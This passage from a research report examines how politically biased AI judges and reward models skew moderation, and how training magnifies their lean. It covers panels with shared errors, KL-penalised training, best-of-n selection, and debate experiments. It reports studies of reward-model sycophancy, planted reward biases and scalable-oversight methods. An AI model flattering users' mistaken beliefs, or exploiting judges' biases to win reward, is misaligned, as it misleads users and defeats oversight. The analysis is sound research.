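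Retraining the judge can sometimes achieve a similar result while keeping a single threshold, as happened when Google added harmless examples to Perspective's training data. Retraining takes more work than changing a threshold, but it corrects the scores themselves and doesn't require anyone to classify users.

### Consistency training

A more recent approach is to reward a model during training for treating opposed topics alike. Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The model writes answers rather than judging them, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

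The method needs two rewards. For the first, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (most left-leaning) to 5 (most right-leaning), and answers at 3 earned the most. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, because a model could otherwise reach the middle by refusing to answer. The second reward, used on separate prompts, was for answering directly instead of refusing or hedging.

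Training used only about 1,000 prompts. The researchers then tested the model on 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, with GPT-5.5 as the grader instead of Gemini.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tone towards both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness on political requests | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% |

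Phan and colleagues' second measure, "helpfulness consistency", is the average helpfulness of all the answers and, despite its name, doesn't compare the sides directly. A high average still limits how unequal they can be. If the model answered the same number of requests about each side, an average of 95.1% means the two sides' averages could differ by at most 9.8 points. With an average of 51.6%, one side could have received nearly all the help. Anthropic's test compares the two sides directly, using prompts quite different from those in training. Its rise from 82% to 98% is therefore the best evidence that the method works beyond the training examples.

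The main weakness is how the middle is defined. If the left-leaning sample answers are moderate and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will be right of centre, and the model will learn to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and checked several models' sample answers before choosing Gemini's. But all the samples still come from a language model, and the researchers have not tested samples that people wrote and labelled. The topics also come only from American and other Western politics.

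Developers could adapt the idea to a moderator by rewarding it for giving the same verdict on both versions of a swapped post. That reward alone would leave a loophole like the one Phan and colleagues closed, because a moderator that allowed everything would be perfectly consistent. The training would also need labelled posts from both sides and a reward for judging them correctly. Developers would have to exclude pairs that deserve different verdicts, like the two jokes about donkeys, from the consistency reward, or the moderator would learn to ignore a difference that matters.

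### Panels and shared errors

A platform can ask several judges and follow the majority instead of correcting one judge. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 94.2% with five. The majority does better because the judges make their mistakes on different texts, so the others can outvote whichever one is wrong.

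Language models often repeat their mistakes when they judge the same texts again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model for several verdicts on each pair of answers and measured the correlation between its errors, ρ, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the verdicts are always right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for those from MiniMax, another Chinese company.

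To predict how accurate a panel will be, Yang and colleagues assume that each text has its own probability q of getting a correct verdict. If p is the average accuracy of one vote, q follows a beta distribution with these two parameters:

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is high, nearly every q is close to 0 or 1. The judge then almost always gets the same texts right and the same texts wrong, so asking again adds little. The table applies the formula to judges that are each right 80% of the time, using correlations similar to the measured ones.

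| Correlation between errors | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.69 (similar to MiniMax) | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 (similar to Qwen3) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

For panels made up of repeated votes from one model, this formula predicted the actual accuracy to within 2 percentage points. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 points. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The measured correlations are stronger evidence than this example that repeated votes add little, because a judge that is usually wrong should get worse with more independent votes, falling to about 43% with five.

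Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

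Shared errors can also lean in one direction. In the test with nine judges, "contradiction" was the right verdict for only 16.5% of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong. A majority vote could not have corrected these mistakes, because no judge dissented. The same would happen on a political question if all the judges had learned the same lean.

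Suppose every judge on a panel wrongly flags 20% of side A's acceptable posts and 10% of side B's. If the judges always flag the same posts, the panel has the same 10-point gap as a single judge, however many members it has. If five judges err independently, the majority wrongly flags 5.8% of side A's acceptable posts and 0.9% of side B's. Both error rates fall sharply, and the gap narrows to about 5 points. But an acceptable post from side A is now nearly seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from side B, up from twice as likely.

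A panel is more promising if its members lean in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues combined their partisan models and reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2% on hate speech, compared with 88.8% for the best single model. On misinformation, the figures were 90.9% and 88.6%. The gain may come partly from combining several models of any kind. They did not report the combined model's errors by target group or news source, so it is unclear whether the gap between sides narrowed.

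The persona experiment's figures above give a rough estimate of how well a politically mixed panel could do. Suppose a platform sent each post to Llama-3.1-70B with either a left-wing or a right-wing persona, chosen at random. It would catch about 57% of attacks on Democrats and 62% of attacks on Republicans. The difference of about 5 points is smaller than with either persona alone, but the platform would still miss around two-fifths of the abuse. It could catch more by removing a post whenever either persona flagged it, but it would then also remove every post that either persona flagged wrongly.

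The judges on a panel may all lean the same way even if they come from different companies, and two versions of the same model can lean opposite ways. Developers therefore need to choose judges by their measured error rates on each side, which requires labelled posts. They also need to pay for several verdicts on every post. If one judge already has a small gap and few errors on the labelled posts, adding partisan judges could make the results worse.

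## What happens to a model trained on a one-sided judge's scores?

A moderation tool that errs against one side harms that side's members one post at a time, but a judge's errors can change how a model trained on its scores answers everyone. Even a small lean in the judge's scores matters, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores best.

### Why developers rely on AI judges

People can't read every answer a model produces during training, and some answers are too hard for them to check. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for human judges who can't tell by reading it whether it will run. Rewarding the right behaviour in such cases is the problem of scalable oversight, a term researchers also use for the proposed solutions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025)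 defines scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

These methods try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones. An AI assistant might help a human rater assess an answer, or two strong models might debate in front of a judge (covered in the next section). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, also describe recursive reward modelling, in which reward models help train more powerful systems, which in turn need more capable reward models. Engels and colleagues study a similar chain, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. A lean in the first judge could pass down such a chain, although a model that writes with a lean doesn't necessarily judge with one.

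### Random errors and one-sided errors

Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers, one favouring each side of a dispute. If its errors are random, it chooses side A's answer half the time on average. Side A could easily win anywhere from 40 to 60 of 100 comparisons, but its share of 10,000 will usually fall between 49% and 51%, so training on those verdicts does little to push a model towards either side.

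Suppose the judge chooses side A's answer 53% of the time. Chance would hide this lean in 100 comparisons, but it would be clear in 10,000, and a model could learn it. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces the random error but not the lean.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show how a minority of raters could shift the overall preference. They hypothesize that distressing work changes what human raters prefer. They haven't tested this, but their arithmetic applies to any bias toward one side. If 20% of verdicts come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose side A's answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many raters there are. If the preference rises from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits it exactly will score side A's answer 0.12 higher than side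 B's, by the Bradley–Terry formula.

### How training magnifies a small bonus

Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. The goal is to maximise:

average score − β × drift

β is the strength of the penalty. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed.

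Consider two possible answers, y and z, with scores r(y) and r(z). When training has reached the best balance, moving a little more probability from z to y gains nothing, because the increase in the average score equals the increase in the penalty:

r(y) − r(z) = β × [log(new ÷ old probability of y) − log(new ÷ old probability of z)]

Rearranging this gives:

new odds of y against z = old odds × exp([r(y) − r(z)] ÷ β)

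Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to every answer that favours side A, and the two sides' scores otherwise follow the same distribution. Adding up each side's answers then cancels every difference except the bonus:

new odds of side A = old odds × exp(b ÷ β)

With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, training multiplies side A's odds by exp(2), or 7.39. A model that favoured each side equally often before training would favour side A 88% of the time afterwards. The table shows results for the same bonus under other penalties.

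| Penalty strength β | Side A's odds multiplied by | Side A's share, starting at 50% | Side A's share, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98% | 86% |

Only the ratio of b to β matters, so a bonus of 0.2 can have a large or small effect depending on β. If β were 0.1, even the 0.12 lead from a 53% preference would turn an even split into 77 to 23.

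### Choosing the best of n answers

Instead of training a model this way, a developer can have it write n answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Suppose each answer is equally likely to favour either side, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the judge scores each answer by its quality but adds 0.2 when it favours side A, the probability that the answer kept favours side B is (0.9ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ) ÷ 2.

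| Answers to choose from | Winning answers that favour side A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

Side A's share rises because a larger n makes the winner more likely to come from the top of the scores, where the bonus gives side A an advantage. In this example, side A's answers can score up to 1.2 and side B's only up to 1. With bell-curve scores, which have no ceiling, side A's share would rise more slowly once n was large.

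Variation in quality also reduces the bonus's effect when a judge picks the best of n answers. If quality ranged from 0 to 2 instead, side A would win 78% of the time with 16 answers and the same bonus, down from 91%. A wider range of quality wouldn't reduce the shift under the KL penalty, as long as the range was equally wide on both sides.

### Filtering the training data

Developers also use judges to choose which texts a model should learn from. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 good answers and 200 poor ones from each side. The judge rejects 10% of side A's good answers and 30% of side B's, and it accepts 40% of side A's poor answers and 20% of side B's.

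| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers kept, of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Poor answers kept, of 200 | 80 | 40 |
| All answers kept | 980 | 740 |
| Share of kept answers that are poor | 8% | 5% |

Side A now supplies 57% of the training data, but a larger share of its answers are poor. A model trained on this collection would get more examples of side A's case, but the examples of side B's case would be better on average.

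One round of filtering can't change the odds by more than the ratio between the two sides' acceptance rates, but repeated rounds could have a larger effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on the good answers that pass, has the new model write the next collection, and filters again. If each new model reproduces the mix it learned from, each round multiplies side A's odds by 900 ÷ 700. After five rounds, an even split would become 78 to 22.

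### What would weaken or reverse the shift

The formula for penalised training assumes that the sides' scores differ only by the bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.) A kind of answer becomes more common exactly when its average value of exp(score ÷ β) is higher than that of the other answers. Here β is the penalty strength, as above, while the paper uses β for its inverse.

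This average depends heavily on the highest scores, so a side with a lower average score can still gain if its scores vary more. Suppose both sides' scores follow bell curves, with side A's average 0.2 higher and standard deviations of 0.1 for side A and 0.25 for side B. With β = 0.4, an even split becomes 58 to 42 in side A's favour. With β = 0.1, it becomes 65 to 35 in side B's favour, because the model has moved towards side B's few highest-scoring answers. In the second case, an auditor who knew only the average scores would wrongly predict a shift towards side A.

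A model that already favours one side in nearly all its answers can shift only slightly further towards that side. If 99% of its answers favour side A, multiplying the odds by 7.39 raises that share only to 99.9%.

Many answers favour neither side, and rewarding balance can keep them common. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are balanced and 10% favour each side. With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 given only to answers favouring side A would raise their share to 45%. If balanced answers earned the same bonus, side A's share would be 11%, side B's would be 1.5%, and the rest would be balanced. Most users would then see no slant, although one-sided answers would favour side A more than seven times as often as side B.

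A judge might also reward agreement with the user rather than with one side. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a judge can favour opposite positions on the same topic, depending on what the user seems to believe. Training would then move the model towards side A for some users and side B for others.

Finally, the formula describes training that reaches its ideal end point, which real training only approximates. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a developer trained a model on private documents, compares a bias planted in a reward model with the resulting bias in the trained model. The bias was 0.48 in the reward model and 0.08 in the trained model on one dataset, and 0.53 and 0.12 on another, so about 17% to 23% of it carried over to the trained model. That proportion depends on the penalty and the training method, but the results show that a strong bias in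 the scores can have a modest effect on behaviour.

### Experiments on the direction of the shift

Apart from the planted bias, the results so far are derivations. The experiments below mostly test whether a model moves in the direction its judge favours. None measures both a political judge's bonus and the penalty, then compares the shift they predict with the actual one.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preferences predict when sycophancy will increase or decrease. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with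 the number of answers on those questions and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that the reward model's preferences caused the changes, because the selection method was the same for both groups of questions.

The most direct political test is in *From Constitutions to Control*, the September 2026 study of adjustable rewards. The researchers turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. One criterion measured how fully an answer developed liberal arguments, and another measured the same for conservative arguments. The researchers raised the weight on one and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount, picked the highest-scoring answer to each training question, and fine-tuned three models on those answers. They used the same questions and candidate answers at every setting.

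All three models moved in the direction of the reward. They also moved on seven topics that were not in the training, including abortion, climate and guns. Across the settings, two of them, Gemma and Qwen, matched or went beyond both the most liberal and the most conservative existing models in the comparison.

This shows that a one-sided reward can change a model's politics well beyond the questions used in training. But the lean was deliberate, and at the strongest settings the judge ranked answers by their political direction before considering anything else. The researchers also asked for candidate answers covering a wide range of political positions, so the judge had more slanted answers to choose from than a model would normally produce. Training used one round of selection instead of repeatedly scoring the model's new answers, so the study doesn't show what prolonged training on a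 slightly biased judge would do.

Another experiment in the same study examined how bias in preference labels affects the trained model. The model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers altered the labels to favour gender stereotypes, trained ordinary reward models on them, and used those reward models to choose answers for fine-tuning. The more biased the labels were, the more often the fine-tuned models gave stereotyped recommendations. This was also true of film recommendations, which had not been part of the training.

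Rewards built from the written criteria passed on much less of this bias. The criteria recorded whether a model treated men and women differently but not which of them benefited, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype. That protection may not extend to politics, because liberal and conservative arguments had separate criteria, and biased labels could give the two unequal weights. Developers could at least see the weights and change them, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

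### Feedback from one party

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained two copies of the same model on the same questions and candidate answers, changing only whether the feedback was Democratic or Republican. They then tested the copies on 160 other opinion questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies diverged in all three model families tested, and stronger training on the feedback widened the difference. Individual answers didn't always move in the expected direction, but the overall political ordering was consistent across runs.

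The size of the effect depends on what the feedback is about. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models trained on liberals' feedback scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' feedback (a pooled effect of 0.049). Training on emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity.

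A small amount of biased feedback can change a model's behaviour. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added examples favouring bold text to a reward model's training data, equal to 1.4% of the original data. A model trained with that reward model used bold text more than one trained with the unaltered version. Training with the unaltered version also strengthened the original model's preference for bold text and lists, so removing the added examples would not have eliminated the bias. A similar share of politically slanted examples might have a weaker effect, because a political position is harder to recognise than formatting.

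### Biases that remain in strong reward models

The experiments with planted biases leave open whether the reward models that developers use have serious biases. Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) found several biases in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of their field. The models reacted to an answer's length and confidence, and they often favored answers that agreed with a mistaken user. On questions that a reward model would otherwise have judged correctly, a user's wrong suggestion led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

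All five reward models' scores also varied with the order of answer options and with how closely a text resembled particular language models' writing. The correlation between score and writing style was only about 0.1 on average, but each reward model had correlations with a magnitude of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. If one side's answers more often resembled a style the judge favoured, that side could get higher scores even though nobody had trained the judge on politics.

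Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases by finding and deleting the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished, for example, long answers from short ones. This reduced the biases for length, expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, answer order. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. A political lean might be similarly hard to remove if the judge's internal signals for political position and for quality overlap.

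A measurable bias doesn't always do much damage, though. When Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose among 64 answers to maths problems, correcting the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The effect may be larger on contested questions, where there is no right answer to offset the bias. The study found biases in the reward models but did not test whether models trained on their scores acquire them.

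### Why the same judge can miss the shift

Developers often evaluate a trained model by having a judge score its answers. If that judge also supplied the training scores, the model's shift toward the side the judge favors counts as an improvement. In the example where side A's share rose from 50% to 88%, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the average score by 0.076 even if the answers were no better. A different judge with the same lean would also inflate the score.

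Asking the judge to measure political lean only partly helps. Suppose a grader uses a scale from −3 (side A) to +3 (side B), but treats answers that favour side A by one point as neutral. Training then moves a balanced model one point towards side A. The grader scores the original model at +1 and the trained model at 0, so the developer concludes that training removed a bias. The grader measured the size and direction of the change correctly but put the centre in the wrong place. *From Constitutions to Control* used a separate model to rate answers. For the same reason, a constant lean in that model could not explain why the answers moved when the weights changed, though it could affect which models appeared neutral.

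As with the panels described earlier, adding judges doesn't help if they all lean the same way. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies models trained on AI judges' scores, also warns about discarding the answers on which judges disagree most, because a lone dissenter may be right. On a political question, the dissenter could be the only judge who doesn't share the others' lean.

Testing the judge before training isn't enough either. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can look identical whether an attempt to remove a bias has succeeded, gone too far, or shifted the bias to another trait. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Training changes what the model writes, and its new answers may be of kinds that the set doesn't represent. In one of Lamparth's experiments, a penalty for length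 shortened a model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Similarly, if a developer removed a judge's bonus for naming one party, the model might learn to use that party's vocabulary instead.

The problem is harder when human reviewers can't easily check the answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that when AI systems are trained to win human approval, their remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but its argument also applies to political slant. If all the reviewers lean the same way, training will remove the slanted answers they object to and keep the slanted answers that seem neutral to them.

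Developers therefore need to ask people from both sides to rate answers from both the trained model and the original. If both sides think the trained model's answers are better, a shared lean is unlikely to explain the improvement. If only one side does, the developers should check whether the model now favours that side more often, and whether the training judge scores that side's answers higher than equally good answers from the other side.

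## Can debate and other aids correct a judge's lean?

People who rate AI answers have leans, and on hard questions they may have little else to rely on. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI system. Researchers hope the arguments will give the judge better grounds for a verdict. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer.

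### How debate and consultancy work

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates in the following steps.

1. The judge reads a claim, says whether it is true or false, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. One AI debater argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false. The judge can then question either of them.
3. They do this three times, and the debaters can attack each other's arguments.
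4. The judge gives a final verdict, a confidence and a written reason.

Consultancy follows the same steps with one AI system. The researchers assign it an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one about half the time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy. But a chatbot normally picks its own answer, a setup researchers call open consultancy, so it may be right far more than half the time.

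### Why true arguments have to persuade better

A judge's starting belief and the two arguments combine roughly like this:

final odds of side A's answer = starting odds × (strength of A's argument ÷ strength of B's argument)

A judge who thinks side A's answer is 80% likely to be right gives it odds of 4 to 1. If both sides' arguments are equally persuasive, the judge keeps that lean. If side B is right and its argument is three times as persuasive as side A's, the odds fall to 4 to 3, and the judge still chooses side A with 57% confidence. Side B's argument would have to be more than four times as persuasive to change the verdict. A judge with no lean would choose correctly if the true argument were even slightly more persuasive, but would be guessing if the two were equally persuasive.

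Supporters of debate expect true arguments to have this advantage because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, but it isn't guaranteed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 369 people in which manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater can mislead a judge by framing true evidence selectively.

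### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on judges with strong beliefs. They recruited 68 judges from a pool of 650 Americans. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half held sceptical ones, such as that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants. It could cite reliable and misleading web pages, but the judges could not open them.

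| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After debate, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not significant. (The text gives p = 0.2. A caption gives p < 0.01, which doesn't fit a difference of that size between samples of about 220.)

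Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy appeared larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. A direct test of whether this advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Part of the overall advantage may also come from who the judges were. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but care may matter more once judges have arguments to weigh.

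### When the consultant is wrong

The consultancy results depend on whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

| Consultant | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Final accuracy, all | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, agrees | Right | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right, disagrees | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong, disagrees | Right | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
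| Wrong, agrees | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant disagreed with the judge, which Rahman and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement often triggered resistance. But the table mostly shows people following the consultant. Three-quarters of those who started out wrong switched when the consultant was right, and half of those who started out right switched when the consultant was wrong. Accuracy fell because most judges started out right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong.

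Sceptical judges resisted bad advice much more often than mainstream judges did. When the consultant was wrong, sceptical judges ended up right in 47% of sessions, compared with 29% for mainstream judges. When the consultant was right, sceptical judges did only slightly worse, at 82% compared with 86%.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Rahman and colleagues balanced true and false claims but report accuracy for both together. Measuring whether errors fall more on one side would require sorting the claims by the side each one helps, then reporting how often true claims were rejected and false claims accepted for each side. Whether a claim is true doesn't determine which side it helps. For example, the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones compares two kinds of mask, but it could help people who doubt masks in general.

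The table shows why this matters, using invented rates for true claims only, half of them helpful to each side.

| | Before debate | After, first case | After, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims helping side A, rejected | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| True claims helping side B, rejected | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| All true claims, rejected | 37.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Side gap | 35 points | 40 points | 10 points |

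Debate improves overall accuracy by the same amount in both cases, but it widens the gap in the first and removes most of it in the second. The published results show that debate helped people with opposed beliefs reach the truth more often. They don't show that it made those people's errors more even, because they are compatible with either case.

### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges assess the same claims. They gave some of these AI judges a persona copied from a human judge, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

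| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

It isn't obvious why giving a model personas with their own beliefs, half of them sceptical, should make it more accurate. At least in consultancy, the persona prompts also included rules about checking cited evidence, so the personas may not be the only cause of the improvement.

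The personas are also poor substitutes for the people they copy. The persona judges were meant to reason like their human counterparts, but the reported agreement after debates (whether or not the debaters knew the judges' personas) was 66.1%, slightly below the 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. A developer who wanted to know how sceptics would judge a debate would still need to ask actual sceptics.

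### Judges who know the model is usually right

A judge can lean towards the AI system rather than a party or a belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked, and answered again. The model's answer was right on three of the four questions. People's final answers were right 71% of the time, which was better than they did alone but worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

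Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But on the questions the model got wrong, the people who had read both arguments did better, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. Their odds in favour of the model's answer also rose less, by 2.9-fold on average, compared with 5-fold for everyone else. The result on wrong answers is promising but exploratory, because the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

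If the benefit of seeing arguments for both answers holds up, it could help reduce a gap in accuracy between sides. When a model is right on 90% of questions where the truth favours side A and 60% where it favours side B, someone who always defers to the model will have the same 30-point gap. Arguments for both answers would help most where the model is wrong, which is more often on side B's questions. Nobody has tested this on political questions.

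The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

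Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed a detail of the model's answer, even if the detail didn't settle the question. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also reached 73%. That group is too small to prove much, but its result gives no sign that the AI answer helped.

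Both models date from 2023, and some of the ways people caught their errors may no longer work. In the first study, many people who overruled a wrong answer did so after GPT-3.5 contradicted itself. Errors would be harder to catch in a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would be right in about 72% of sessions, slightly more than after debate. Debate may still be the safer choice where a model's errors fall mostly on one side, since those are the errors a trusting judge will miss.

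### People and AI judges in October 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the latest comparison of human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each person first chose between two general beliefs, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built one, and then between two specific statements. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose between the statements again.

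Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. In debate, 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The table separates judges by their general belief. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 its belief in the prompt.

| Judge and starting belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
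|---|---|---|
| People, right belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| People, wrong belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, right belief | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92.0% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wrong belief | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

Among people, debate cut the accuracy gap between those who started out right and those who started out wrong from 42 points to 26, mostly by helping the second group, who still did slightly worse than a coin toss. With Claude, the gap grew from 78 points to 85. Neither of Claude's shifts in debate was significant, but both were significant in a variant where the judge answered a related question afterwards. Consultancy narrowed Claude's gap to 54 points, mainly because Claude gave up correct answers, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement.

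The title slightly overgeneralizes about AI judges. Most of the models tested did not improve significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given beliefs in the same way, improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, and its accuracy with wrong beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-5.2, with no assigned belief, improved from 84.8% to 90.4%.

The human result is also less secure than it looks. Of the study's 507 participants, only 92 were in the main debate test and 80 in consultancy. A 95% interval around the final 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group.

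The choice of topics is the bigger limit for contested questions. Carro and colleagues picked subjects most people know little about, because politically divisive questions often have no agreed answer. Someone who wrongly thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist, for example, has no party or community to defend. The AI judges' beliefs were also artificial, and the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Some models that kept their assigned view may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to weigh the arguments. Outside experts did not check the statements.

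The models were fairly recent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 from late 2025. Stronger judges might do better, but they would also face stronger debaters.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

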